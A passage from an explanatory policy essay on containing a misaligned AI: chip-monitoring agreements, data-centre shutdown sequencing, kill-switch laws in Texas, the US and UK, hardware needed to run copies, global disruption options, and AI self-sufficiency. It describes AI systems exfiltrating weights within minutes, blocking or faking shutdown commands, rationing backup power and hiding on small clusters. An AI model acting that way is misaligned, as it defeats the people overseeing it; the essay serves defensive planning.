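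The agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and could do smaller training runs freely. The coalition could change these limits later. People could keep using existing models, including some trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, such as DeepSeek-R1.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues want them to combine sales records, compulsory reporting, data on electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Their proposal would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

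If the 16-chip rule held a secret group to 16 H100s, the group would need roughly two years to do 10²⁴ operations of training. This assumes each chip runs at half its top speed for low-precision arithmetic, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen chips would then do 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and take about 6 × 10⁷ seconds. With 1,600 hidden chips, the group could finish in about a week.

This is why MIRI doesn't think it is enough to monitor new chips. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, so the old ones still matter even as they become a smaller share of the total. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 10,000 chips and the world already has 500,000 that nobody monitors. If companies then buy 49.5 million monitored chips, inspectors will be watching 99% of all chips, but the other 1% will still be enough for fifty dangerous runs at once. Asking owners to register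 old chips voluntarily wouldn't solve this, because some would refuse, and the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Inspectors also need to know where a chip is before they can check what it is being used for.

The delay would shrink as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, the 16 chips that need two years to train a given model today would need about eight months after one year of progress, 80 days after two and 27 days after three. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research on training methods as well, although a few researchers with a new idea would be much harder to detect than a data centre.

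Carlsmith calculates in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that, at a similar rate of progress, a secret project with a tenth of the leading developer's computing power could catch up in a little over two years if the leader stopped. A project with a hundredth could catch up in about four and a half years. A pause might slow this progress by leaving fewer researchers and chips for experiments, but AIs that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith thinks an agreement could work for at least a few years and doubts that it could work for decades.

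Timing also matters because developers need thousands of chips to train an advanced model but far fewer to run a copy. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, and Scher and colleagues say this would require more invasive measures. It may already be late to prevent some dangers. If Haigh is right that anyone will be able to download models with Astra's hacking abilities during 2027, a limit on future training won't remove those models, but it could still prevent much more capable ones.

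MIRI also gives two reasons not to rely on strengthening the world's defences while AI development continues. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to use and extremely hard to defend against. And even if computer systems could eventually be secured, AIs might be able to attack them before that work was finished.

### The political obstacle

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. In mid-2025, they judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as building trust and sharing information, and adding restrictions as governments become more concerned.

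Carlsmith agrees that political will is the main obstacle, but he argues that two rivals might have good reason to stop together. In his example, a country thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, winning the race reduces the risk from 60% to 50%, but if the rival is holding back, racing raises it from 10% to 50%. So the country may be willing to hold back if it trusts the rival to do the same. The figures are invented, and the argument fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary.

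Inspections could create that trust, but they would expose secrets. An international body might have to examine how a new American model worked to judge whether it was safe, and American officials would fear that the body's Chinese staff would pass the details on. Carlsmith also worries that a body strong enough to control AI everywhere could concentrate power dangerously. MIRI accepts that its plan carries some risk of authoritarianism, but considers the risk greater if a handful of people end up controlling superintelligence.

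A country might also break the agreement openly. MIRI would let existing chips stay in use, so a government that expelled the inspectors might be able to train a dangerous model before others could stop it. If countries had instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. MIRI chose the more lenient plan as a compromise with what governments might accept. In Schwartau's terms, MIRI accepted a shorter delay and relies on good inspections and a firm response to detect and stop a violation before that delay runs out.

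### What each position has to assume

These proposals differ mainly in what they assume about the AI's abilities, how widely its copies have spread, and how much warning people will get.

| Position | Capability | Dispersal | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical delay gives people time | The AI can't find a harmful plan with little or no slow physical work | People can still reach the copies, or can protect everything the copies might attack | People recognise the attack before the delay runs out |
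| Only AI can stop AI | The attacker is too capable for people, but the defenders can match it and stay loyal | The defenders can reach the copies and have enough computing power to beat them | People may get very little, but they must have prepared the defenders beforehand |
| People must act earlier | Nobody has yet trained the dangerous system, and training it still takes many chips | Governments can find nearly all the chips | Governments act on forecasts and early signs, before an attack |

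The assumption that the defending AIs would be loyal is the hardest to justify, because people would have to trust AIs whose abilities would make disloyalty hard to detect. If people could make AIs that reliable, they might also have been able to prevent the attacker's misalignment, unless a more careless developer built the attacker. Acting earlier would use familiar methods, since governments have inspected factories and controlled dangerous materials before, but they would have to make large sacrifices before anyone could prove that the danger was real.

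There may also be a period when a dangerous AI exists but most of its copies still run in a few known buildings. Karnofsky's concession applies to this period, and a chip register like MIRI's would help people find the buildings. Vermeer's paper doesn't assess local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, because he was looking for options that could reach the whole world, but he thinks they are probably a critical part of any overall strategy against rogue AI.

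## Can people cut off an AI's electricity and computers?

As long as most copies of a dangerous AI run in a few known buildings, people can stop them by shutting the buildings down. Stopping them is harder if the owner refuses or the site generates its own electricity, and much harder once copies are running elsewhere.

### Shutting down one data centre

In the earlier example, an AI seems to be sending its own weights out of a data centre at two in the morning. The companies that run the site can switch off their own equipment without asking a government. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends that organisations keep an emergency shutdown for AI agents, to quickly "pull the plug" if one behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. But at a large site, different companies may develop the AI, own the servers, run the building and supply the electricity, and each can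 cut off something different.

| Who acts | What they can switch off | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | The model, everywhere the company runs it | Stolen copies; any copy that can block the command |
| Server owner | Its servers and their network links | Copies on other companies' servers |
| Building operator | All power inside the building, including backup power | Copies in other buildings |
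| Electricity company | The supply from the grid | The whole site, until its backup power runs out |

The developer can usually act fastest, because it only has to send a software command. However, an AI with enough access to the servers might block the command or fake the confirmation that it worked. Software can't stop a technician from pulling out a cable, but this is usually slower because the technician has to get to the cable.

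The order of the cuts also matters, because the AI could be copying its weights elsewhere during the shutdown. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection can send a terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. If staff cut the grid supply first, batteries and generators will keep the servers running and any copying will continue. They would do better to unplug the network first, then cut the power between the backup supply and the servers, and finally shut down the generators so that nothing can restart.

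Suppose the alert arrives as the transfer begins. Managers take an hour to agree on a shutdown, a technician unplugs the network in 10 minutes, and the night staff spend another 50 minutes switching off the servers. The AI stops after two hours, but a complete copy had left the building after 13 minutes. If the technician had been allowed to unplug the network without waiting for approval, the transfer would have stopped after 10 minutes, with about three quarters of the file sent. That permission would have saved an hour, far more than the technician could have saved by working faster.

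Switching off the servers leaves the model's weights on the drives. Investigators will probably want to keep the weights to find out what went wrong, so someone also has to make sure nobody restarts the model.

### How long backup power lasts

If nobody inside the building will cooperate, the authorities might try to cut its electricity from outside. Data centres typically have batteries that last several minutes, which is long enough for diesel generators to start. The generators can then run the site for as long as they have fuel.

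Suppose a site uses 100 megawatts and stores enough diesel for a day. A generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre of diesel, so the site burns about 600,000 litres a day. When the tanks are empty, it needs twenty deliveries of 30,000 litres every day, and the police could easily turn the lorries away at the gate.

The generators' fuel tanks would last a day with all the servers on, but an AI that controlled the servers could switch off 99% of them and run its most important copies on the rest. If the site's electricity use fell by 99%, a day's fuel would last for 100 days. In practice it would run out sooner, because the building still needs some cooling and large generators waste fuel when they have little to power. Even so, cutting the grid supply might leave a small group of copies running for weeks. To stop them quickly, somebody would have to go inside or persuade the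 staff to act.

### What the Texas law allows

Texas already has a law that lets people outside a data centre cut its electricity, although legislators wrote it to prevent blackouts. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 20 June 2025, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). The law lets the state's grid operator, ERCOT, remotely disconnect large electricity users when the grid is under extreme stress. This power has become known as a "kill switch", according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*.

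The legal power applies during firm load shed, when the grid operator has to cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid working. It covers non-critical users that connected after 31 December 2025 and receive electricity at the transmission network's high voltage, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. Pillsbury, another law firm, says electricity companies must install whatever equipment they need to reduce these users' supply. Utility Dive also describes a voluntary programme in which users of at least 75 megawatts could reduce their demand or switch to backup generators when asked.

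The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* lets ERCOT require a large customer to either use less electricity or run its own backup generators, which is very different from a power to stop an AI. Both options relieve the grid equally well, but if the customer chooses the generators, every server stays on, along with any AI running on them.

The law also doesn't make a dangerous AI grounds for cutting power, and its mandatory cuts don't cover data centres that connected before 2026. It does provide equipment that a later law could use for another purpose. According to Butler Snow, developers of new sites must also tell the authorities whether they have backup generation for at least half of their demand, which is one of the first things anyone planning a shutdown would want to know.

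The number of sites under the law could grow quickly. In October 2025, projects asking to connect to the Texas grid had a combined demand of 205 gigawatts, up from 56 gigawatts a year earlier, according to *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas* (Brown, Gerbas and Irvin, 2025). Data centres made up 70% of that, or about 144 gigawatts. These figures probably overstate what companies will build, because a developer may apply for several sites and use only one. State regulators were still writing the detailed rules in November 2025.

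### Proposed powers to stop an AI

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give the government a power aimed specifically at AI. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models, cut off users and shut the technology down completely. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to the U.S. Congress, and it isn't law.

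The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include an AI unintentionally killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million of damage. The Secretary could also act before such harm occurs if an AI interferes with a shutdown, hides its actions from a monitoring system or gains access to its own weights without permission. Incidents during structured safety tests don't count.

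The order would go to the AI company, which would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and confirm that it had complied. Government inspectors would then check that it had. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. A company that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

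A company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order, and the bill doesn't say whether the court could pause it in the meantime. The government might also be slow to order a shutdown, because the Secretary has to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first, and a company could take up to 15 days to report an incident after learning about it. The order would come too late to stop a 13-minute transfer. It would be more useful in a crisis that lasted for days, especially if the company was reluctant to switch off a profitable product.

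The bill might also miss a powerful model that a developer kept for its own use, because its definition applies to companies that offer the technology to others. The government could change that definition by regulation. The bill would do little about a stolen copy on somebody else's servers, since the original developer may have no way to switch it off.

In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting ministers shut down data centres as well as AI systems. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations that let a minister order a shutdown if there were reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had helped to compromise important computer systems and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Lieu's bill requires an incident to have already occurred, whereas the British minister could act on a reasonable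 belief that an attack was in progress.

Sobel's amendment is also more practical about how a shutdown would happen. Data centres used for AI would need suitable equipment, a secure way to receive the minister's instructions and regular emergency exercises. The exercises would reveal problems such as a night shift with no key to the generator room. If an operator broke these rules, or seemed about to, officials could receive powers to close the premises and turn off the systems. The operator could then ask the High Court for relief, including compensation.

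Eleven other MPs from several parties sponsored the amendment, but the government didn't endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. On 3 June 2026 the UK Parliament website still listed it as not yet considered by the House of Commons. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. He called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

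The government rejected Clement-Jones's proposal, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot. The government argued that Britain can't simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people from building or misusing them abroad. This is a good objection to relying on a British shutdown to stop an AI already running in many countries, but a weaker reason for having no power over an AI whose only copies are in Britain.

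The ThoughtSpot executive adds that a large organisation may run thousands of AI models and agents on shared systems, so shutting everything down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent would. He recommends finding out which passwords and network connections each agent can use, so that staff can withdraw them individually. That is sensible for ordinary accidents, but an AI that has learned to break into systems may have far more access than it was given, so people may still need to be able to shut everything down.

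In September 2026, British ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Restricting access could stop customers from using a model, but it wouldn't necessarily turn off the servers running it.

### Data centres with their own power stations

A grid operator can only withhold electricity that comes through the grid. Some data centres get theirs directly from a power station on the same site, which can keep supplying the servers after the operator disconnects the site. The authorities then have to stop the power station, and how they could do that depends on its fuel.

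| Electricity source | What people outside could withhold | What would probably happen |
|---|---|---|
| The grid, with diesel backup | Grid supply and fuel deliveries | The site runs until its tanks are empty |
| Gas turbines on site | Gas from the pipeline | The turbines soon stop, unless the site stores another fuel |
| A nuclear reactor next door | Almost nothing at short notice, because a reactor can run for well over a year between refuellings | The reactor keeps running until its operators shut it down |
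| Solar panels and batteries | Nothing | The site keeps running, with less power at night |

Gas turbines therefore move the chokepoint from the grid operator to the pipeline company. People can use that chokepoint only if someone has worked out beforehand which valve to close and who has the authority to close it. Closing the valve might also cut off gas to nearby homes. If the power comes from a reactor or solar panels, people have to disconnect the cables between the power source and the servers, because cutting off fuel from outside won't work.

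According to Pillsbury's summary, when a large user shares a site with a power station, Texas regulators can require the user to reduce its demand when the grid is under stress. They can also require the power station to make electricity available to other customers. These conditions come with permission to connect to the grid. If a data centre never connects, ERCOT has no grid supply to cut.

Companies have good commercial reasons to want their own power stations, since waiting for a grid connection can delay a project by years. Governments could allow this and still be able to cut the power by requiring a hand-operated switch between the power station and the servers. Sobel's amendment would allow ministers to demand this kind of equipment. The switch would be cheap to add during construction, but it would need guards, and an attacker or a disgruntled employee could also use it.

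### How much hardware a copy needs

All these measures depend on the authorities knowing which buildings to shut down. A copy of the AI running elsewhere needs far less than a whole data centre. It mainly needs enough fast memory to hold the weights.

A model's weights are made up of numbers called parameters. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips can hold the weights, and 16 leave some room for the model's working memory. Seven chips could hold the weights if engineers stored each parameter in half a byte, though this might make the model slightly less accurate.

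MIRI's proposed limit of 16 unmonitored H100s looks less strict for running a model than for training one. A secret group with 16 chips would need about two years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations, but could start running a stolen one immediately. The chips could also handle many conversations or tasks at once.

Sixteen H100s use around 20 kilowatts with their supporting equipment and cooling, about as much as three home chargers for electric cars. Inspectors looking for unusual electricity use would easily notice a 100-megawatt data centre, which uses 5,000 times as much, but they would have much more trouble finding 16 chips in the back room of an office. Renting the chips would also be fairly cheap, at about $23,000 a month if each chip cost $2 an hour.

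Hijacked home computers would be much less useful for a model this large. A good graphics card might have 24 gigabytes of memory, so the AI would need more than 40 cards to hold one set of weights. The cards would also have to exchange data constantly over home internet connections, which would make the model very slow. An escaped AI would probably look for servers instead, and their owners could disconnect them if they knew it was there. A smaller model could run on a single home computer, so this limit gets weaker if developers learn to fit the same abilities into fewer parameters.

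It is less clear whether an AI could arrange all of this by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models on tasks they would have to complete to copy themselves, such as obtaining computing power. The success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. These were simplified tasks in controlled settings, so the results don't show that a model could spread across the real internet and keep its copies running while people tried to remove them. But given these results, it would be unwise to assume that a model could spread only if a person stole it.

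The copies might also be in places where a shutdown order has no effect, such as the protected servers that Karnofsky imagines AIs arranging before they reveal themselves.

### Trying to stop every copy at once

If copies of an AI are running all over the world, switching off one building stops only the copies inside it. Vermeer examined two ways to disrupt computers or networks almost everywhere, and his results give some idea of how much harder it is to shut an AI down once it has spread. He didn't test whether cutting power to individual data centres would work while people still know where the AI is.

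The more violent option is to explode nuclear weapons at the edge of space. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and electronics. At full strength, the pulse could put 500 volts across a one-centimetre piece of metal, which might be enough to destroy small components.

The main difficulty is that a strong pulse covers a relatively small area. The weapon must explode less than about 100 kilometres up for its pulse to reach full strength on the ground. The pulse may then reach more than a million square kilometres, but it stays above three quarters of full strength over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with pulses this strong would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take about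 150. The explosions couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each.

Even then, many of the AI's computers might survive. A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have this protection. The electricity grid would be more vulnerable because its long wires pick up more energy. The attack might therefore stop an AI by cutting off its power, but the people trying to fight it would lose power too. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and fire back.

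Vermeer concludes that this would be viable only under extremely unlikely conditions. If people know which buildings to target, he thinks cutting power to a group of data centres, or even a whole region, would probably be better.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive. It wouldn't delete any copies of the AI, but it might stop them from spreading or working together. One way is to attack the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. It depends on 13 main servers run by 12 organisations, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers store these addresses, so most lookups would continue for about a day. An AI could avoid the problem by saving the numerical addresses it needs.

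Another way is to make the largest network companies stop announcing the routes that data can take. If they all stopped at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all these companies, though, and most are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

People could instead physically disconnect the internet's exchange points, where different networks connect to each other, and its undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables. Traffic is heavily concentrated, so Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most of it. But satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still work, and he considers a complete physical shutdown impossible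 in the time available.

A partial shutdown of the internet might still be useful, because slower connections would delay the copying of weights, though they would not delay the short instructions that existing copies send each other. People would then have to find and remove those copies without normal internet access, while hospitals, banks and electricity companies also struggled without it.

### Data centres in other countries

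A country's laws give its officials no right to enter a data centre abroad, but the officials may still be able to give orders to the company that runs the AI if that company is based at home. Under Lieu's bill, for example, an American developer might have to stop its model on servers in several countries. Such orders wouldn't work for a model developed by a foreign company or government, which would leave persuading the other country or attacking the data centre.

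*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one country makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. This threat should deter each country from trying. The proposal relies on a physical chokepoint, because a very large data centre is hard to hide and easy to damage.

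Such an attack is much less certain to stop the project. The attacker has to know which of many data centres matters, and the owner may keep copies of the weights elsewhere. Destroying a building with 100,000 chips would set back a training run that needed all of them, but it might do almost nothing to a finished model that could move to 16 chips in another city. The other country might also treat the strike as the start of a war, and after a near miss it would have good reason to spread its computers out or put them underground. The threat is therefore more credible against training than against an existing AI, which is the harder case for anyone facing a misaligned AI.

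*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States instead make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter the military uses that rivals might find for their AI, without restricting the pace of AI progress. This approach avoids the danger of striking first, but computers that are harder for an enemy to disable may also be harder for their owners to shut down if the AI on them turns out to be misaligned.

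Persuasion is more likely to work when the AI threatens both countries, because the host government can send its own staff to the building. Suppose American officials discover that a misaligned AI has taken over a data centre in China. They wouldn't need missiles if Chinese officials believed them and switched the data centre off. But the Chinese officials would have to rule out that a rival was tricking them into closing one of their most valuable sites. The Americans might be able to prove their claim only by revealing how they had been spying on the site.

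## How long could an AI last without human labour and new chips?

If people can't get into the buildings where an AI runs, or persuade the owner to shut them down, they can still stop helping it. Technicians could refuse to replace failed parts, and suppliers could refuse to sell it chips. This would eventually stop any of today's AIs, because people make, install and repair everything these AIs run on. It might take minutes or many years, depending on which help people withdraw.

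### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, describes the point at which humans could no longer defend themselves by refusing to help an AI. A self-sufficient AI is a population of AIs, with the robots, factories and power stations it needs, that could keep growing indefinitely if every human died. It would have to repair its own machines. Eventually it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build power stations to run the chips.

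The definition depends on what AIs control as well as what they can do. An AI that knew how to run a power station with robots still wouldn't be self-sufficient if people ran all the power stations. Cotra doesn't expect the gap between ability and control to last long, because companies could work faster and more cheaply by handing the work to AIs. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the AIs were good enough.

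In the conversation Asterisk magazine published in June 2026, Cotra and Lee gave forecasts decades apart. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance of never happening. His median is 50 years. Neither forecast comes from a detailed model. Lee relies on the delivery robots and on his reporting on self-driving cars, which also took longer to spread than he expected. Cotra assumes that companies will automate physical work and software at the same time, and that AIs will become much more intelligent.

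### Hands, repairs and know-how

Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands, but the robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra suspects their main problem is poor brains, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind ours. Robots can dance, he says, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it, because they lack the human hand's many touch sensors and precise movements.

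Engineers may not have to copy the human hand exactly. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, mentioned the argument that infrared and other sensors could make up for a poor sense of touch, just as radar helps self-driving cars whose cameras are worse than human eyes. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to suit them, such as with bigger knobs. His forecast therefore depends more on how often robots break than on how dexterous their hands are.

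Suppose factories make 10 million robots a year. If each robot lasts a week before a motor wears out, only about 190,000 will be working at any time. If each lasts five years, there will eventually be 50 million. An AI with short-lived robots would have to use many of them to repair or replace the others.

Cotra asked Lee whether he would trust a steady trend in robot production once one had clearly begun. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over thirteen. Lee agrees that manufacturing trends are fairly predictable. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. But he doesn't think anyone has built that prototype yet, so much of their disagreement is about whether the 10 to 20 years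 have started.

They also disagree about know-how. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop one particular machine from going wrong. Cotra gives two reasons why AIs might manage better. Companies may already have trained them on these jobs, since chip factories can't keep up with demand and automation could help build more. Future AIs may also be good at learning an unfamiliar job from textbooks and experiments, even if they do it badly at first.

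Lee doubts that automation would speed up the factories much, because he guesses that machines already do most of the routine work and people are there to fix what goes wrong. If he is right, the jobs still done by people are those with the fewest examples for AIs to learn from.

A partly automated economy might need very few people. Cotra asked whether a thousand unskilled workers, wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI could direct them, might sustain an AI population alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks such an arrangement could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but would need tens of millions of people. Somebody has to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables, and these jobs are spread across the world. Cotra guesses that today's AIs also depend on tens of millions of people, though nobody has counted them.

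A shortage of good robots can't rule out Cotra's forecast, partly because robots aren't the only possible way to replace human labour. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves, which would make most of today's factories unnecessary. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades.

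### Factories that make the chips

Lee's argument about know-how is strongest for advanced chips, which very few factories can make. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern compares the industry to a bow tie, with a handful of factories as the knot between the many materials and skills they draw on and the chips they make for every kind of product. An industry comparison from 2012 counted 20 manufacturers of an old generation of chips but only five of the newest. A major reason is cost. A factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, while Taiwan's TSMC expected to spend more than $26 billion on one it was preparing to start in 2015. Those figures are old, but they show why an AI would have trouble replacing the big factories with many small, hidden ones.

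The factories in turn depend on machines from a few specialised suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Each is about the size of a city bus and costs more than $200 million, according to insideHPC's *TSMC's ASML Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Down* (2024). Technicians have to service them continually, and according to Evertiq's *ASML*, the machines would probably stop working if the technicians left.

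ASML may also be able to switch off its chipmaking machines from abroad. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had told the Dutch government it could disable them remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Other outlets repeated the story, including the South China Morning Post in *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, but they all relied on Bloomberg's anonymous sources. ASML declined to comment to TNW (2024). According to The Register, it isn't clear how the shutdown would work, and ASML confirmed only that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance.

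The remote switch is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. Defenders can be more confident that the machines would stop if ASML withdrew its technicians and spare parts, although this would take longer. An AI might block a remote command, but it couldn't service the machines itself without good enough robots.

Both methods stop the production of new chips. They do nothing to the chips that an AI already has.

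### How quickly chips wear out

Suppose an AI can't get any new chips and nobody repairs the old ones. If they fail at a constant rate *r* per year, the number still working after *t* years is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀e^(−*rt*),

where *N*₀ is the number at the start. Half the chips remain after ln 2/*r* years, or about 0.69/*r*. The table shows what happens at three failure rates.

| Failures per year | Half remain after | Left after 30 days | Left after 5 years |
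|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 99.8% | 86% |
| 9% | 7.7 years | 99.3% | 64% |
| 30% | 2.3 years | 97.6% | 22% |

The 9% figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024, which used 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. According to Lockwood, faulty GPUs interrupted the training 148 times in 54 days, and problems with their high-bandwidth memory interrupted it another 72 times. If each of these 220 interruptions had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost 1.3% of the chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year.

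*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. It describes a job on about 32,000 chips that was interrupted 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers. Faults in GPU computing and high-bandwidth memory caused about 30% of these interruptions. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the same calculation gives a failure rate of about 3% a year. Some of this improvement may come from Meta's policy of quickly removing chips that misbehave, which stops them from interrupting the job again.

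Salpekar and colleagues also estimate that a job using 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes, or about 29,000 a year. If every failure destroyed a chip, the loss rate would be roughly the 30% in the table. That is far too high, because the interruptions in the smaller job included software bugs, bad cables and maintenance.

Even a fault in the chip itself is often temporary. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures that end when the program restarts on the same hardware from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. Restarting was enough for 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, while a study of 256 GPUs found that it could resolve 73%. An AI in control of the servers could usually restart a program without human help.

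Permanent failures are also hard to count from the number of servers that operators take out of use, because operators remove some servers for being slow or as a precaution (*From Detection to Recovery*, 2026). GPUs can also decline gradually. Recent Nvidia models, for example, can replace faulty rows of memory with spare ones. At Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois, engineers replace GPUs that repeatedly report a failure to do this (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, 2025).

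Some operators have had much worse results. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the supplier. At those rates, half the hardware would fail in one to three years if nobody repaired it. But the rates cover hardware in general, so they don't show how long the chips themselves would last.

The best long record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) analysed 19,319 of its older GPUs in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*. Of these GPUs, 4,220 had one of two serious faults that often led staff to replace the GPU. That is roughly 4% a year over about six years, or somewhat more if many of the GPUs served for a shorter time.

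But Titan's failures didn't happen at a constant rate. One of the two faults was most common at around three and a half years, so the simple formula would have overestimated early losses and underestimated later ones. Cooling also mattered. *SSH-Net* (2026) found that GPUs at the top of Titan's cabinets were less likely to survive than those at the bottom, where the cold air came in.

Keeping Titan running also took a lot of human labour. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that Titan's GPUs went through three rounds of rework, two on their mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards. Both faults that Min and colleagues studied were signs of failing resistors, which are small parts on the circuit board. An AI without technicians could lose an expensive chip because it couldn't replace a cheap part on the same board.

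Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in constant use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* points out that more than 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of the Titan supercomputer survived for three years. The popular claim that heavily used AI chips last three years at most comes from an unnamed person who claimed to be an architect at Google's parent company, and whose identity Tom's Hardware couldn't verify (*Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*). Companies often replace working chips because newer ones do more work with the same electricity, but an AI that couldn't buy new chips would have no reason to throw the old ones away.

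### What would stop an AI sooner

None of these failure rates would help people much in a crisis lasting days. Even at 30% a year, an AI would still have more than 97% of its chips after a month. The rest of the building is a more immediate problem for the AI. Delta had eight system-wide outages in about two and a half years, and Cui and colleagues found that GPU errors caused none of them. Networks caused three, file systems two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disrupted the power supply caused one.

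Without electricity, the chips stop when the backup supply runs out. If the cooling fails, they soon have to slow down or switch off to avoid damage. In a hall with 3,000 cubic metres of air and servers that use 1 megawatt, the air would warm by 30°C in under two minutes if it absorbed all the servers' heat. The real rise would be slower because the walls and equipment would absorb some of the heat.

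An AI could gain time by switching off most of its servers, as it could when running on backup fuel. With 99% of them off, the same temperature rise would take about three hours, and at such low power the heat might escape through the walls quickly enough to keep the remaining chips running. Cutting the cooling could therefore deprive an AI of most of its computing power within minutes, but might not stop it completely.

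Withholding new chips mainly limits growth, and AIs could offset some of the shortage with more efficient software. Cotra expects them to run out of such improvements eventually, but until then the improvements could more than make up for chip failures. If better software doubled the number of copies each chip could run every year, an AI losing chips at 30% a year would still have nearly 50% more copies after the first year. Defenders who stop chip sales and wait could therefore face more AIs running on fewer chips.

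A ban on new chips is much more useful before a dangerous AI exists, when it can stop a developer from training one, as MIRI proposes.

### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

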